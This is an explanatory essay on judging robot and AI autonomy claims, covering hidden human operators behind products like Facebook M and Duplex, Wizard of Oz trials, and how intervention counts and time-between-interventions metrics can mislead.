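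A delay by itself is weak evidence of a hidden operator. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* noted "tell-tale delays" in some of M's better answers, but a developer can add a pause on purpose. Leviathan and Matias found that Duplex sometimes sounded more natural if it waited before replying to a complicated sentence. Delays can also have ordinary causes, such as slow lifts at visiting time. Steady response times are also poor evidence that there are no operators, because operators may work in shifts around the clock or in several countries.

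### Unannounced tasks

A company that knows when a test will happen can put extra people behind the system. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through. He also arranged for an employee of one investor to try the app, and the employee believed afterwards that it worked as described. A surprise purchase later might not have helped, because the SEC alleges that Nate's engineers had a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly complete any later orders from them. The tester therefore has to be unknown to the company as well as unexpected, which in practice means using ordinary accounts in the names of people it has no reason to recognise.

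Unusual requests can expose a hidden operator, but the results are hard to interpret. In HuffPost's *I Used an 'Anti-Turing Test' to Prove Facebook's A.I. Has a Human*, an early user of Facebook's M describes making elaborate requests, such as for night-time wallpapers that showed several named landmarks. The replies came slowly and contained typing errors. The user thought this suggested a human but didn't prove it, since faulty training could have caused the errors. M then offered to telephone businesses, so the user invented one and gave an office landline as its number. A few minutes later, a woman called from a number that a reverse look-up matched to Facebook.

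The call proved that M had at least one person behind it, but not what share of the work people did, and the writer left that question open. The same test would also be less useful today. Software can now handle odd requests and speak convincingly on the phone, so neither versatility nor a human-sounding voice is much evidence of a human operator.

Surprise tests also give poor estimates of how common human help is. *The New York Times* placed more than a dozen bookings through Duplex in 2019, and people made the calls for three of the four that succeeded, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). If people made only a quarter of calls, as Google said, a random sample of four would include three or more human calls about 5 percent of the time, but these calls were not a random sample. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes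 actually humans* (2019) reports that Google passed a booking to a person if, for example, the name sounded like a prank, the customer's phone number was foreign or the restaurant was in a hotel. One of the reporters' calls went to a person because Google did not know whether the restaurant took bookings. An evaluator who invents strange requests may get more human help than ordinary customers do, and so make a system look less autonomous than it is.

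For a delivery robot, a fair version of the test would use routes picked at random from the previous month's work and add a small, harmless change, such as a chair in the corridor, without telling the company.

### Cutting the operators' link

The most direct check is to disconnect the operators and see what the system does without them. For a robot, this test belongs in a closed area with soft obstacles, no patients, and someone holding a physical stop button. The evaluator blocks the connection, sets a task and changes the layout between runs, because a robot replaying a rehearsed routine could also work without an operator.

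In the hospital fleet, a robot that people had been driving all along would fail on the first run. Occasional help is much harder to detect. If 2 deliveries in 100 would fail without an operator, there is a 67 percent chance that all of 20 runs will succeed. A tester would need about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and that assumes the closed area is as difficult as the hospital.

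A failed run can also mislead. Many robots also use the network for maps, lift controls and heavy computing, so they may stop when it goes down even if no person ever helps them. Ideally the evaluator would block only the operators' channel, but must first identify it. An engineer in the next room with a handheld controller could still operate the robot after the building's internet connection was cut, so it helps to have someone watch the people as well as the robot.

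Accidents sometimes reveal hidden operators by interrupting their work. The indictment against Saniger, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life, describes a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 that caused a backlog of Nate orders. Saniger then allegedly had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. The disaster would probably not have slowed software running on American servers. It can help to compare a company's performance records with the dates of outages, strikes and public holidays in places where it employs staff, though a well-staffed backup centre would hide the effect.

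### Whether hidden staff are a passing stage

Companies often defend hidden staff as a normal part of development. People do what the software can't yet do well, their work becomes training data, and over time fewer people are needed. Kelley's calendar program followed this path in the early 1980s. Keeping people involved can also be considerate. 9to5Google reports that Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's assistant, said in 2019 that the company was not "aggressively" trying to remove people from Duplex, because doing so might make the calls worse for restaurants.

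Duplex is the best case for this defence. In 2020 Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported that 99 percent of Duplex calls were entirely automated, up from roughly 64 percent the year before, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of call. By then Duplex was also calling businesses to ask about their opening hours, which is surely easier than negotiating a table, and those calls had produced over 3 million updates, compared with a little over a million completed bookings. The 2020 figure may also exclude calls that human operators placed themselves. Still, a system that needed people for only 1 percent of its calls had improved a great deal, even if some of the calls were easy.

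M began with much the same plan. Facebook said at the launch that M was "supervised by people", though a user who asked M about itself got the vaguer answer that people helped to train it. M's contractors recorded the steps they took to answer each request so that software could learn from them. But M never passed 30 percent automation, according to an estimate WIRED reported from someone familiar with the project. Facebook closed M in January 2018, after about two years. By Quartz's count, it had about 2,000 users.

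Part of the trouble was that M's team underestimated how much data it would need. Leek (2016) reports in *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?* that the team first expected to need tens of thousands of examples before software could reasonably replace a person, and later millions or more. The breadth of the job probably explains much of that difference. M's users could ask for almost anything, whereas Leviathan and Matias credit Duplex's progress partly to limiting it to narrow subjects that developers could explore thoroughly. Capable human helpers may have added to the problem, because users who get good answers to hard questions are likely to ask more hard questions.

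Operators can also slow the decline by stepping in too often. A later chief executive of Presto argued that its agents did this, which kept the AI from handling the unusual orders it most needed to learn from. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* describes the company's plan to have agents step in less. An executive has reasons to prefer this explanation to the simpler one that the software was not good enough, but the two are easy to tell apart. If agents stepped in too often, the AI would have handled many of the orders they took over correctly on its own.

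The development defence is a forecast, so an evaluator can ask what share of the work was done without people in each month since launch, using one definition and the same kinds of task throughout. M's monthly figures would have shown by its second year that the forecast was failing. Even if the share has risen steadily, the company should say how many people are helping today.

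## Running trials with and without the operator

The checks for hidden operators can show that people help a system, but not how much the help matters. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the system on the same tasks with and without an operator and compare the results. A capable operator can make a poor robot look good in the first run, and the run "without an operator" often still includes some human help that nobody counts.

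### What each run measures

A successful run under full teleoperation is evidence of what a robot's hardware can do with a skilled operator, not of its software's abilities. A failed run is harder to interpret. If a hospital robot gets stuck in a doorway, the robot may be too wide, the operator may be out of practice, or the controls may not give the operator important information, such as the sense of touch that NEO's headset lacks.

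Suppose the hospital company sends its robots on the same 100 routes three times. The robots complete 97 deliveries when operators drive the whole way, 96 when the robots drive themselves and operators step in as usual, and 91 when nobody helps. The three failures under full teleoperation probably come from the hardware or the building, and better software might close much of the gap between 91 and 97. In normal service, the operators save about five deliveries in every hundred, which the company could not have learned from the two runs with operators alone.

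Service records cannot replace a run without operator help. In month 6, at least 3,920 deliveries had no intervention, but operators left most of those robots alone because they were doing well, so the sample largely excludes deliveries on which a robot got into trouble. A run in which operators may not step in includes both easy and hard routes.

Someone still needs to hold a stop button, and each press should be counted in the results as an intervention. The robot should carry only supplies that no patient is waiting for.

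### Keeping the wizard within the machine's limits

A wizard can see and hear things the software may miss, and has common sense it may lack. In the hospital, an operator with access to the security cameras could see a bed coming round a corner and hold the robot back, whereas the robot would have driven on if it had only its own cameras. If the trial is meant to test the robot, the wizard should see only what the robot's sensors deliver, preferably after its software has processed the data. For a robot that takes spoken requests, this means the wizard should read the speech recogniser's text, including its mistakes, without hearing the nurse.

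The wizard's controls should likewise offer only actions that the robot could carry out by itself, at speeds it could manage. A written script should settle the common choices in advance, because two wizards may otherwise make the robot behave differently in the same situation. For example, the wizard could call the lift again after 60 seconds at a closed door, and send the robot back to its base after a second failure.

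The evaluator can also measure the wizard's errors against the script. Before the trial, the wizard should do practice runs until he or she follows the script reliably. During the trial, the log should record each command, the event that prompted it, and the time of both. Someone else can then check a sample of recordings for wrong or slow choices. Timing matters because the robot will look hesitant if the wizard hunts for the right button, and quicker than any software could be if the wizard guesses what a nurse is about to say.

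These rules are too strict for early design work, when the aim may be to find out what people want from a robot that doesn't exist yet. A developer can start with an unrestricted wizard and remove some of the wizard's information and choices in each round, until the wizard has roughly what the software will have.

*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction published between 2001 and 2011. About 91 percent restricted what the wizard, the person controlling the robot, could make it do, but only 11 percent restricted what the wizard could perceive. Only 5.4 percent reported training the wizard beforehand, and two studies (3.7 percent) reported measuring the wizard's errors. Some researchers may have done both without reporting it, but their readers cannot know how much of the robot's smooth or clumsy behaviour came from the wizard. Riek therefore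 proposed reporting guidelines covering how many wizards took part, what training they had, whether they knew the hypothesis and how the experimenters dealt with their mistakes.

The 2025 review *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* did not count training or errors, so it cannot show whether those habits have improved. It does suggest that operators still perceive more than the machine could. In 22 of its 70 studies, a person did some or all of the sensing or acting. Operators who handled the robot's speech mostly picked from preprogrammed phrases. Those who did its listening in effect gave it perfect speech recognition. The software used in such studies fell far short of that, especially with children, groups and noisy rooms.

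In the same review, fully autonomous robots featured in about 83 percent of the laboratory studies but only 62 percent of those in real-world settings. The reviewers suggest that robots can work alone more easily in laboratories. If so, a hospital robot's success without an operator in an empty test corridor is weak evidence that it could work alone on a ward at visiting time.

### A robot tutor without its teacher

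Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, ran a trial that removed the human operator after she had taught the robot. In their method, called SPARC, the robot at first acts only when the operator selects an action on a tablet. It learns from these choices and begins to suggest its own actions, which it carries out unless the operator cancels them within a short delay.

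The researchers tested SPARC with 75 children aged 8 to 10 at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child played four rounds of a touchscreen game about food webs, in which animals die unless the child moves them to something they can eat. The robot could encourage the child, give reminders or move an animal closer to its food as a hint. It chose from 655 possible actions using 210 measurements of the game and the child's recent behaviour.

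The children were split into three groups of 25. In the passive group, the robot gave instructions and then offered no help during the game. In the supervised group, the teacher guided the robot while it learned. In the autonomous group, a program accepted every suggestion the robot made, so the robot acted on its policy, the learned rule for turning what it senses into actions.

One person, a psychology doctoral student, taught the robot throughout. She did not know the hypotheses or how the learning worked, though she later became a co-author. After she practised in two sessions, the researchers erased what the robot had learned. She and another experimenter stayed in the room, out of the child's sight, for all three groups, so any effect of their presence should have been similar across groups. These are good precautions, but a trial with one teacher cannot show how well the robot would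 learn from another.

The researchers tested the children's knowledge before, during and after the game. They then calculated each child's learning gain, the share of the material unknown to the child at the start that the child had learned by the end. The gain averaged 0.12 in the passive group, 0.11 in the supervised group and 0.14 in the autonomous group.

The passive robot offered no help, yet it did as well as the robot working alone and the robot under human supervision. The tests therefore did not separate good tutoring from none, and their results could not show whether the robot had learned to tutor. A company could still truthfully report from these figures that its robot taught as well alone as under supervision. A comparison of this kind needs a group that is expected to do worse, and a measure on which that group actually does worse.

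The game itself provided a better measure, the number of different correct pairs of animal and food each child found in a round. The researchers compared groups with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference between groups with how well they fit no difference. They took a factor above 3 as strong evidence of a difference, one below a third as evidence of no difference, and anything in between as inconclusive. Children found more pairs with the supervised robot (a factor of 512) and the autonomous robot (246) than with the passive one. The factor between the supervised and autonomous robots was 0.15, which is evidence of no difference.

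This is real but limited evidence that the robot kept some of its usefulness without the teacher. It is limited partly because the robot's hints directed children to the pairs the researchers were counting. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done as well. To attribute the result to the teacher's lessons, they would have needed a fourth group with a robot that gave hints and encouragement at random.

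The researchers also compared the robot's actions with and without its teacher. When it encouraged a child on its own, the robot used only the kinds of action she had used. For all five kinds that they could analyse, its timing roughly matched hers, measured from when the child had last fed an animal. But it used four of the five at different rates from hers, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive.

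The order of the sessions is another weakness. The autonomous group had to come last because the robot needed all 25 supervised sessions to learn its policy. By then the experimenters had more practice, and children may have heard about the game from classmates. The passive sessions ran alongside both the supervised and autonomous ones, so comparing children from early and late passive sessions could have shown whether results drifted over time. A stronger design would have frozen the policy after training and randomly assigned new children to a supervised or an autonomous robot in the same weeks.

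The most useful result for anyone who judges autonomy by counting interventions is the teacher's workload. The researchers expected her to accept more of the robot's suggestions over time, reject fewer and start fewer actions herself, but none of the three changed noticeably over the 25 sessions. But according to her diary, she cancelled nearly everything in the first three sessions for fear of an inappropriate action, and from about the twelfth she let the robot carry out many of its suggestions. By the end she found the robot easy to control, though she still tended to block suggestions she considered valid. The researchers think the robot made suggestions too often for her to judge each one properly.

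When the researchers removed the teacher, the robot did about as well as before on the game measures, even though the intervention counts had shown no sign of learning over 25 sessions. Interventions can therefore stay flat even when a robot needs less help than it gets. SPARC could also produce a misleading fall in interventions, because it counts a teacher's silence as consent. A teacher who stopped paying attention would cancel fewer actions, and the robot would seem to be improving.

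### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

*Learning from the Wizard* (Knox, Spaulding and Breazeal, 2016) separated training from testing more cleanly. The title refers to building a robot's policy from records of Wizard of Oz sessions. An operator first controlled a small social robot while 29 participants played with it. The researchers then divided the recordings into tenth-of-a-second steps, described each step by 122 measurements, such as the time since the child last acted, and trained a statistical model to predict what the operator would do next.

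The researchers then ran a randomised experiment with 85 new participants, children aged 4 to 8, who played a colour-mixing game on a tablet without a robot, with the teleoperated robot or with the autonomous one. The operator and the model chose from the same 30 actions. They never controlled the robot in the same session, so any fault in its behaviour was clearly due to one or the other.

Children with a robot differed significantly from those with only a tablet on several of 11 measures of behaviour. For example, they smiled more and volunteered to play for longer. Children with the autonomous robot and those with the teleoperated robot did not differ significantly on any of the 11. An experimenter who did not know which robot each child had met asked whether a person was controlling it. Of the children with the autonomous robot, 52.8 percent thought so, compared with 47.2 percent of those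 with the teleoperated one. Knox and colleagues conclude that the autonomous robot preserved the benefits of the teleoperated one.

They may be right, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that they are. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the groups were the same, and with few participants, even a large difference may not be significant. If the 85 children were split evenly, each group had about 28. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time, and the usual corrections for testing 11 measures at once would make a miss even more likely.

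The tablet-only group shows that the measures could detect the presence of a robot, but not that they could detect a robot's bad decisions. Small children might smile at a robot that moved and spoke at random. The children's guesses are also weak evidence of competence, because a robot can be hard to tell from a human operator when both do the job badly.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. After the trial, the evaluator calculates a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The two systems count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Running too few trials makes the interval too wide to fit, so a small sample can't establish equivalence. An evaluator who is removing an operator usually needs only the one-sided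 version, called a non-inferiority test, because it doesn't matter if the robot does better alone.

In the hospital example, 96 of 100 deliveries arrived with the usual help and 91 of 100 without it. If the company treats these as separate samples, the difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.15), but that does not show that the operators make no difference. The 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from 2 points in favour of the unaided robots to 12 points against them. If the hospital can tolerate a shortfall of 3 points, the trial has not shown whether the unaided robots meet that standard.

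A larger trial could settle the matter. If the robots' true success rate is 95 percent with or without help, about 830 deliveries in each group would give the company an 80 percent chance of ruling out a shortfall of 3 percentage points. The two groups together would need less than half of the 4,000 deliveries the fleet makes in a month.

The company should choose the margin and the number of deliveries before it sees any results, since otherwise it could pick a margin that its robots happen to meet. *A systematic review on reproducibility in child-robot interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) recommends reporting whether the researchers registered the study in advance and how they chose the sample size.

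The Bayes factors in the SPARC trial are more useful than a bare "not significant", because a low factor is evidence that there is no difference, not just a failure to find one. But a Bayes factor does not show how large a difference might remain. As a rough estimate from the groups' confidence intervals, the autonomous robot's pupils could have learned between 0.04 less and 0.10 more than the supervised robot's, on a typical gain of 0.12. The school would have to decide whether a possible loss of a third of the benefit is acceptable.

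### Search robots with and without an operator

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), Robinson, Williams and colleagues studied teams of ground robots that search for objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins representing survivors. The study's 16 missions were modelled on a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which the robots' developers had tied for the top score.

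The researchers first reviewed four one-hour runs in caves. Operators had driven the robots directly for less than 4 percent of the time, mostly to send them into new areas, which suggested that the robots might manage alone. To test this, the researchers ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor site, six with an operator who could intervene freely and six in which the operator could not direct the robots once they had set off. They hid 16 objects on each course and changed the layout every day. The table shows how many objects the robots found within the time limit.

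| Course | Operator | Found with operator's help | Found without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | A | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | B | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the total without help as 81 out of 96, which matches the lists of finds only if it includes two that came too late in one mission. With or without those two, the robots found most of the objects by themselves. In three of the six pairs, they did as well as with help.

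Most of the gap comes from a single mission. On the second course, an obstacle left a narrow passage that the robots could not get past, and they found 7 objects while the assisted team found 14. The operator thought a brief push from a person, or a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. Averaging the scores hides this pattern. An operator who is unnecessary on most missions but doubles the score on one is worth keeping, unless someone can predict which missions will be difficult.

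Six pairs are too few to measure the operator's value precisely. Operators added 1.8 objects per mission on average, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 object fewer to 5 more. Treating each object as a separate sample would make the result look more certain than it is, because one blocked passage can make a team miss several objects. The reported rate of emergency stops was 34 percent lower with an operator, but this is based on only two stops with an operator and three without.

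People still did important work in the missions run without an operator directing the robots. The software raised many false alarms, so an operator checked each detection before it could count toward the score. Safety pilots followed the robots with emergency stops, and staff had already placed the radio relays that kept the robots in contact. The trial therefore tested whether the robots could explore without directions, a narrower question than whether they could run a search alone. That test was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, but someone who read only the words "full robot autonomy" could easily miss the distinction.

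Each operator always ran the assisted mission first and then watched the unaided one on the same course. By then they had a good idea where the objects were, which may have made real detections easier to recognise. The researchers forbade operators to correct a detection's label or position, and had an independent person check the recordings for fair scoring. They could also easily have reversed the order for half the pairs. Both operators were experts with about 100 earlier missions each, so a novice might have helped less, or done harm. One of the experts recalled taking over during a cave run, out of distrust for the software, and rolling the robots over.

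In the assisted missions, operators guided the robots for much longer than they drove them by joystick. Robinson and colleagues report direct driving as 7.6 percent of mission time in one passage and 1.25 percent in another. But for 70 percent of the time, the robots were following an operator's directions, for example to explore one area before another.

Helping the robots slowed the operators' response to new detections. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at one while directing robots, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they only watched. They also rated the assisted missions as more demanding. After watching the robots work alone, they said they would intervene less in future. A trial without the operator can therefore lead operators to intervene less afterward, and a company might wrongly credit its software for the drop.

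An operator's mood can have a similar effect. One operator said he felt more need to intervene on a day when he was in a bad mood, though he thought the harder course might also have been a reason. *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards*, a proposal for a research workshop, describes the influence of wizards' experiences on results as under-explored. Until researchers know more, an evaluator can at least use several operators and assign them to runs at random.

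### Consent and deception

Participants in a Wizard of Oz trial are deceived, and they may also confide in a robot without knowing that a stranger is listening. In *Wizard of Oz*, Manavi, Carros and colleagues draw on years of work with a humanoid robot in care homes. They advise researchers to get participants' agreement to the method and to explain which parts of the robot's behaviour come from a person. Participants should also know what is recorded and whether the wizard, the person operating the robot, sees live video, a transcript or nothing. The team prefers to keep the wizard in the same room, where residents and staff can see them working.

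Few researchers are open with users about how far people control the robot. According to *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, users knew this in 10 of the 22 studies with a human operator. In eight of those, the users operated the robot themselves, and in the other two, the operator's face appeared on a screen.

Researchers usually justify hiding the operator by arguing that people behave differently once they know. Manavi and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant change in behaviour, but failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants beforehand that a person may be controlling some of what the robot does and may see them through its cameras, without saying when. Afterwards, the researchers should explain exactly what the operator did and delete the recordings of anyone who objects. In a hospital,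 patients and visitors who pass the robot cannot all sign a form, so the ward needs clear notices, and the researchers should keep the operator's video no longer than the trial requires.

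## Counting interventions and comparing published figures

Few evaluators can run a fleet without its operators, so most must judge it from figures that the company supplies, such as the hospital fleet's 2 interventions per 100 deliveries. Whoever produced that figure had to decide what counts as an intervention, whether to include help that the robots asked for, whether to leave out minor cases, and what to divide the total by. Published figures differ in all four respects, and these choices can change the result greatly. For one inspection robot, using a different number of hours in the calculation changes the average time between interventions from 78 hours to one hour.

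### What goes into the count

People counting interventions need a rule for where one ends and the next begins. If an operator nudges a hospital robot three times in 15 seconds to get it past a trolley, that could count as one intervention or three.

In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) had to decide what counted as one intervention for four-legged robots that walk through woodland and measure trees. On 16 missions in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, a safety operator followed the robot with a remote control and took over when it got stuck or was about to hit something. The researchers merged all commands within ten seconds into one intervention, partly because the operators differed in how they reacted, and counted 67 interventions. A shorter window could have produced a higher count from the same recordings.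 The ten-second window is arbitrary, but that does little harm as long as the rule stays the same and readers know what it is.

Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024), in *AutoInspect*, used a much broader definition, counting every change a person made to the system's state. They ran an inspection robot for 49 days at a robotics test site and for 35 days beside the JET fusion reactor in Oxfordshire. Some interventions were normal use, such as sending the robot on an extra mission, so the researchers sorted them into minor ones, which did not interrupt the system; serious ones, such as restarting the camera software; and "fatal" ones, which meant restarting all the software or the hardware. At the test site, 12 of the 25 interventions were minor, and at the reactor, 10 of the 16 were.

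These grades describe how much repair the robot needed. A hospital would learn more from grades based on what the intervention prevented, such as an injury, a failed delivery or a short delay. Restarting a frozen robot in an empty corridor could count as "fatal" on the AutoInspect scale, while braking briefly to avoid hitting a patient's foot would rank lower. Ideally the grader would not know which month a recording came from.

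It is harder to decide whether to count help that the robot requests, because the answer depends on whose time the evaluator cares about. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes running mobile robots in offices and a care home for the elderly. Its main measure, total system lifetime, is how long a robot stays available for autonomous work. The clock restarts if the robot has a failure it cannot recover from or needs expert help it did not request. The longest lifetime was 28 days.

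Hawes and colleagues did not restart their count of a robot's time without an engineer when a bystander helped it. When a robot's bumper touched something, a safety switch cut the motors, and the robot used its screen and loudspeaker to ask someone nearby to push it clear. Over the two deployments in 2015, which totalled about 62 days, the robots recovered from bumper stops 177 times, or nearly three times a day. A robot that went four weeks without an engineer may therefore have gone less than a day without a push. There was good reason to treat the two kinds of help differently, since a passer-by can push a robot but cannot repair its software. In a hospital, though, the passer-by is often a nurse, and helping the robot takes time from other work.

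An intervention count also leaves out failures that nobody corrects. At the AutoInspect test site, 57 of 730 planned inspections failed, more than four times the number of serious and fatal interventions.

### One log, six measures

Suppose the hospital company's log also records how long each intervention lasted. The average was 30 seconds in month 1 and 90 seconds in month 6, both well below the five minutes allowed in the payroll check. Suppose too that a delivery takes 20 minutes and covers 500 metres, and that the fleet grew from 5 robots to 20 with one operator on duty throughout. The company can then calculate six measures from the same log.

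| Measure | Formula | Month 1 | Month 6 | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Interventions ÷ deliveries | 0.20 | 0.02 | How long each one lasts |
| Operator time per delivery | Total intervention time ÷ deliveries | 6 s | 1.8 s | How many interventions there were, and how urgent |
| Share of time under human control | Total intervention time ÷ robots' working time | 0.5% | 0.15% | Frequent short rescues |
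| Mean time between interventions | Robots' working time ÷ interventions | 1 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min | What counts as working time |
| Mean distance between interventions | Distance travelled ÷ interventions | 2.5 km | 25 km | How hard the route was |
| Machines per operator | Robots in service ÷ operators on duty | 5 | 20 | How busy the operators are, and how long robots wait |

The intervention rate fell tenfold, but operator time per delivery fell by only about 70%, because each intervention now lasts three times as long. Deliveries quadrupled over the same months, so the company can truthfully announce that its robots need help a tenth as often, even though total operator time rose from 100 minutes to 120.

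Machines per operator rose fourfold only because the company bought more robots. One person can easily handle two hours of interventions a month, and could have done so in month 1. In this case, the ratio doesn't show whether the robots improved.

Small changes in any of these figures may be due to chance. If interventions happen independently, a count of 80 will commonly vary by about 18 either way, which is twice its square root. A month with 70 interventions would then be no evidence of improvement. In practice interventions tend to cluster, as they did in both the forest and AutoInspect trials, which makes the monthly count vary even more.

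The share of time under human control equals the average length of an intervention divided by the mean time between interventions. In month 6 that is 90 seconds divided by 16 hours 40 minutes, or 0.15 percent. A reader who has any two of these numbers can calculate the third and check whether it is plausible, which helps to catch errors.

*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for delivery robots on pavements that lets an operator type an instruction, sketch a path or draw an arrow and leave the steering to the software. In a pilot study over about 2.8 kilometres, it reports 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres and human control for 1.73 percent of the time. At one metre per second, a robot covers 100 metres in 100 seconds, so the 17 interventions would have shared 1.7 seconds, or a tenth of a second each. Nobody can take over a robot and hand it back that fast. The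 count may record single steps of the control software, or the time share may leave out some of the help. Until that is clear, it would be a mistake to compare the 17 with a count of takeovers from another robot.

### Longer takeovers, fewer interventions

Ma and colleagues also showed in a simulation how operators can lower an intervention count without any change in the robot. They fed recorded video to several navigation programs and used a separate program to classify each frame by whether a person would have needed to take over. They then varied the assumed length of each takeover. The table gives the results for CityWalker, an earlier navigation program they had retrained on their own data.

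| Assumed length of a takeover | Takeovers per second | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.98 | 19.6% |
| 1 second | 0.40 | 40.3% |
| 2 seconds | 0.28 | 54.5% |
| 3 seconds | 0.21 | 60.7% |

The count fell by almost four fifths while the person's share of the driving tripled. While a person is in control, the software can't make the mistake that would have triggered the next takeover. The rates are very high because the researchers chose difficult clips and gave the programs deliberately inaccurate targets, but in any fleet the count can fall while the person's share rises. A hospital operator who used to release a robot at the lift door, take over again inside and take over once more on the way out may decide to keep control for the whole ride, replacing three interventions with one long one.

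This could account for part of the hospital fleet's tenfold fall. If operators began keeping control for three times as long and each long intervention replaced three short ones, the robots' need for help fell by a factor of about three. The count alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened or whether the easy problems disappeared and only slow, difficult ones remain.

### Which hours to divide by

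Staniaszek and colleagues report a mean time of 78 hours between interventions at the AutoInspect test site, excluding minor ones. The robot spent most of that time standing on its dock. It ran two missions each weekday, averaging eleven and a half minutes, plus a few for visitors. Over the seven weeks, it completed 84 missions with 13 hours of active work and had 13 serious or fatal interventions, an average of one per hour of active work.

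The 78 hours must therefore include time on the dock, although the exact calculation is unclear. Dividing all 49 days by 13 gives about 90 hours, not 78. For the reactor, dividing 35 days by six interventions gives exactly the 140 hours reported. The robot was active there for 19.5 hours, or 3.25 active hours per intervention.

| | Test site | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and fatal interventions | 13 | 6 |
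| Reported mean time between them | 78 h | 140 h |
| Active hours for each | 1 h | 3.25 h |
| Missions for each | 6.5 | 13.5 |

Including the time on the dock is reasonable for some purposes. One fault at the test site appeared only after the computer had run for a long time and slowed down from heat, so the idle hours helped expose it. The five fatal interventions at the reactor happened because a program sometimes shut everything down when an operator reconnected. How often that happens depends on how often people log in, whatever the robot is doing. But a hospital that wants to know how often a robot will need rescuing in a corridor should divide by hours spent in corridors. The choice of hours also affects the robot's apparent improvement between the two sites, which is a factor of 1.8 by the reported figures and more than 3 by active hours.

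Hawes and colleagues recognised that a robot could achieve a long lifetime by doing nothing, so they added an autonomy percentage, the time a robot spent on tasks divided by the time it was allowed to work, which was mostly office hours. The percentage was 51.1 in the deployment that included the 28-day run. If the robot was allowed to work eight hours each weekday, it would have spent about 80 of its 160 permitted hours on tasks over four weeks.

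Despite its name, the autonomy percentage mainly measures how busy the robot was. Charging the battery during office hours lowers it. Human help lowers it only by taking up time, so a quick push from a passer-by hardly affects it.

The STRANDS robots covered 116 kilometres in about 2,500 hours of system lifetime, with an average run of 58 hours. Hawes and colleagues compare them with the earlier CoBot robots, which covered 1,006 kilometres in about 1,280 hours but averaged only 23 minutes per run. The CoBots could not charge themselves, so no single run could last for days. Each project did better on the measure it aimed for, and neither result shows which robots needed less help.

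The forest trials raise another question, which is how to treat a mission without any interventions. Mattamala and colleagues calculate the mean time between interventions as the average length of the stretches in which the robot controlled itself:

mean time between interventions = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) ÷ N

Here each t is the length of one stretch and N is the number of stretches. They calculate the mean distance the same way. A mission with no interventions counts as a single stretch, so one such mission in Switzerland, which lasted 461 seconds, has a mean time of 461 seconds. On a longer mission, the same robot might have gone on for an hour or fallen over a minute later.

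Adding up all 16 missions avoids this problem. The robots walked 4.1 kilometres in 2.8 hours with 67 interventions, or one every two and a half minutes and every 62 metres. Mattamala and colleagues also report that the robots were autonomous for over 90 percent of the time and 80 percent of the distance. Both descriptions are accurate, because most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. But someone who heard only "90 percent autonomous" probably wouldn't guess that a person had to walk behind the robot and step in every two and a half minutes.

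The researchers are careful not to claim a trend. Their software and sensors changed between campaigns, and so did the seasons and the undergrowth.

### Faster robots and time limits

Dividing by hours can also make a faster robot look less reliable. *Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, describes a test in which a robot repeats a task for an hour. An intervention occurs when the robot exceeds a time limit or, with a physical robot, when the operator has to stop it. The company reports tasks completed per hour alongside the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions.

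A humanoid robot running Tommoro's software packed items from two bins into boxes on a moving conveyor. It completed 124 tasks in an hour and averaged 137 seconds between interventions, so a person stepped in about 26 times. A competing model, π0.5, completed 19 tasks with 46 seconds between interventions after standard training. When trained on Tommoro's data, π0.5 completed 79 tasks with 95 seconds between interventions, which suggests that much of the gap came from the data.

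In simulation the company compared a slower and a faster version of its own software.

| | Slower version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per hour | 250.5 | 572.6 |
| Mean time between interventions | 72.4 s | 39.2 s |
| Interventions per hour | About 50 | About 92 |
| Interventions per 100 completed tasks | About 20 | About 16 |

The faster version needs help more often per hour but less often per task. A factory with one supervisor for many robots might prefer the slower one, because the supervisor can give only so much help in an hour. A hospital that must make 4,000 deliveries a month would prefer the faster one, if it were equally safe. Reporting only one of these rates could mislead either buyer.

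A fixed time limit makes the count depend less on how nervous the operator is, an advantage over the forest trials, but it also sets a floor on the measured time between interventions. The simulated tasks had limits of 15, 15 and 30 seconds, an average of 20. One competing model succeeded in 0.5 percent of its attempts and still recorded 20.4 seconds between interventions. A robot that did nothing would have scored about the same, and doubling the time limits would have doubled its apparent reliability.

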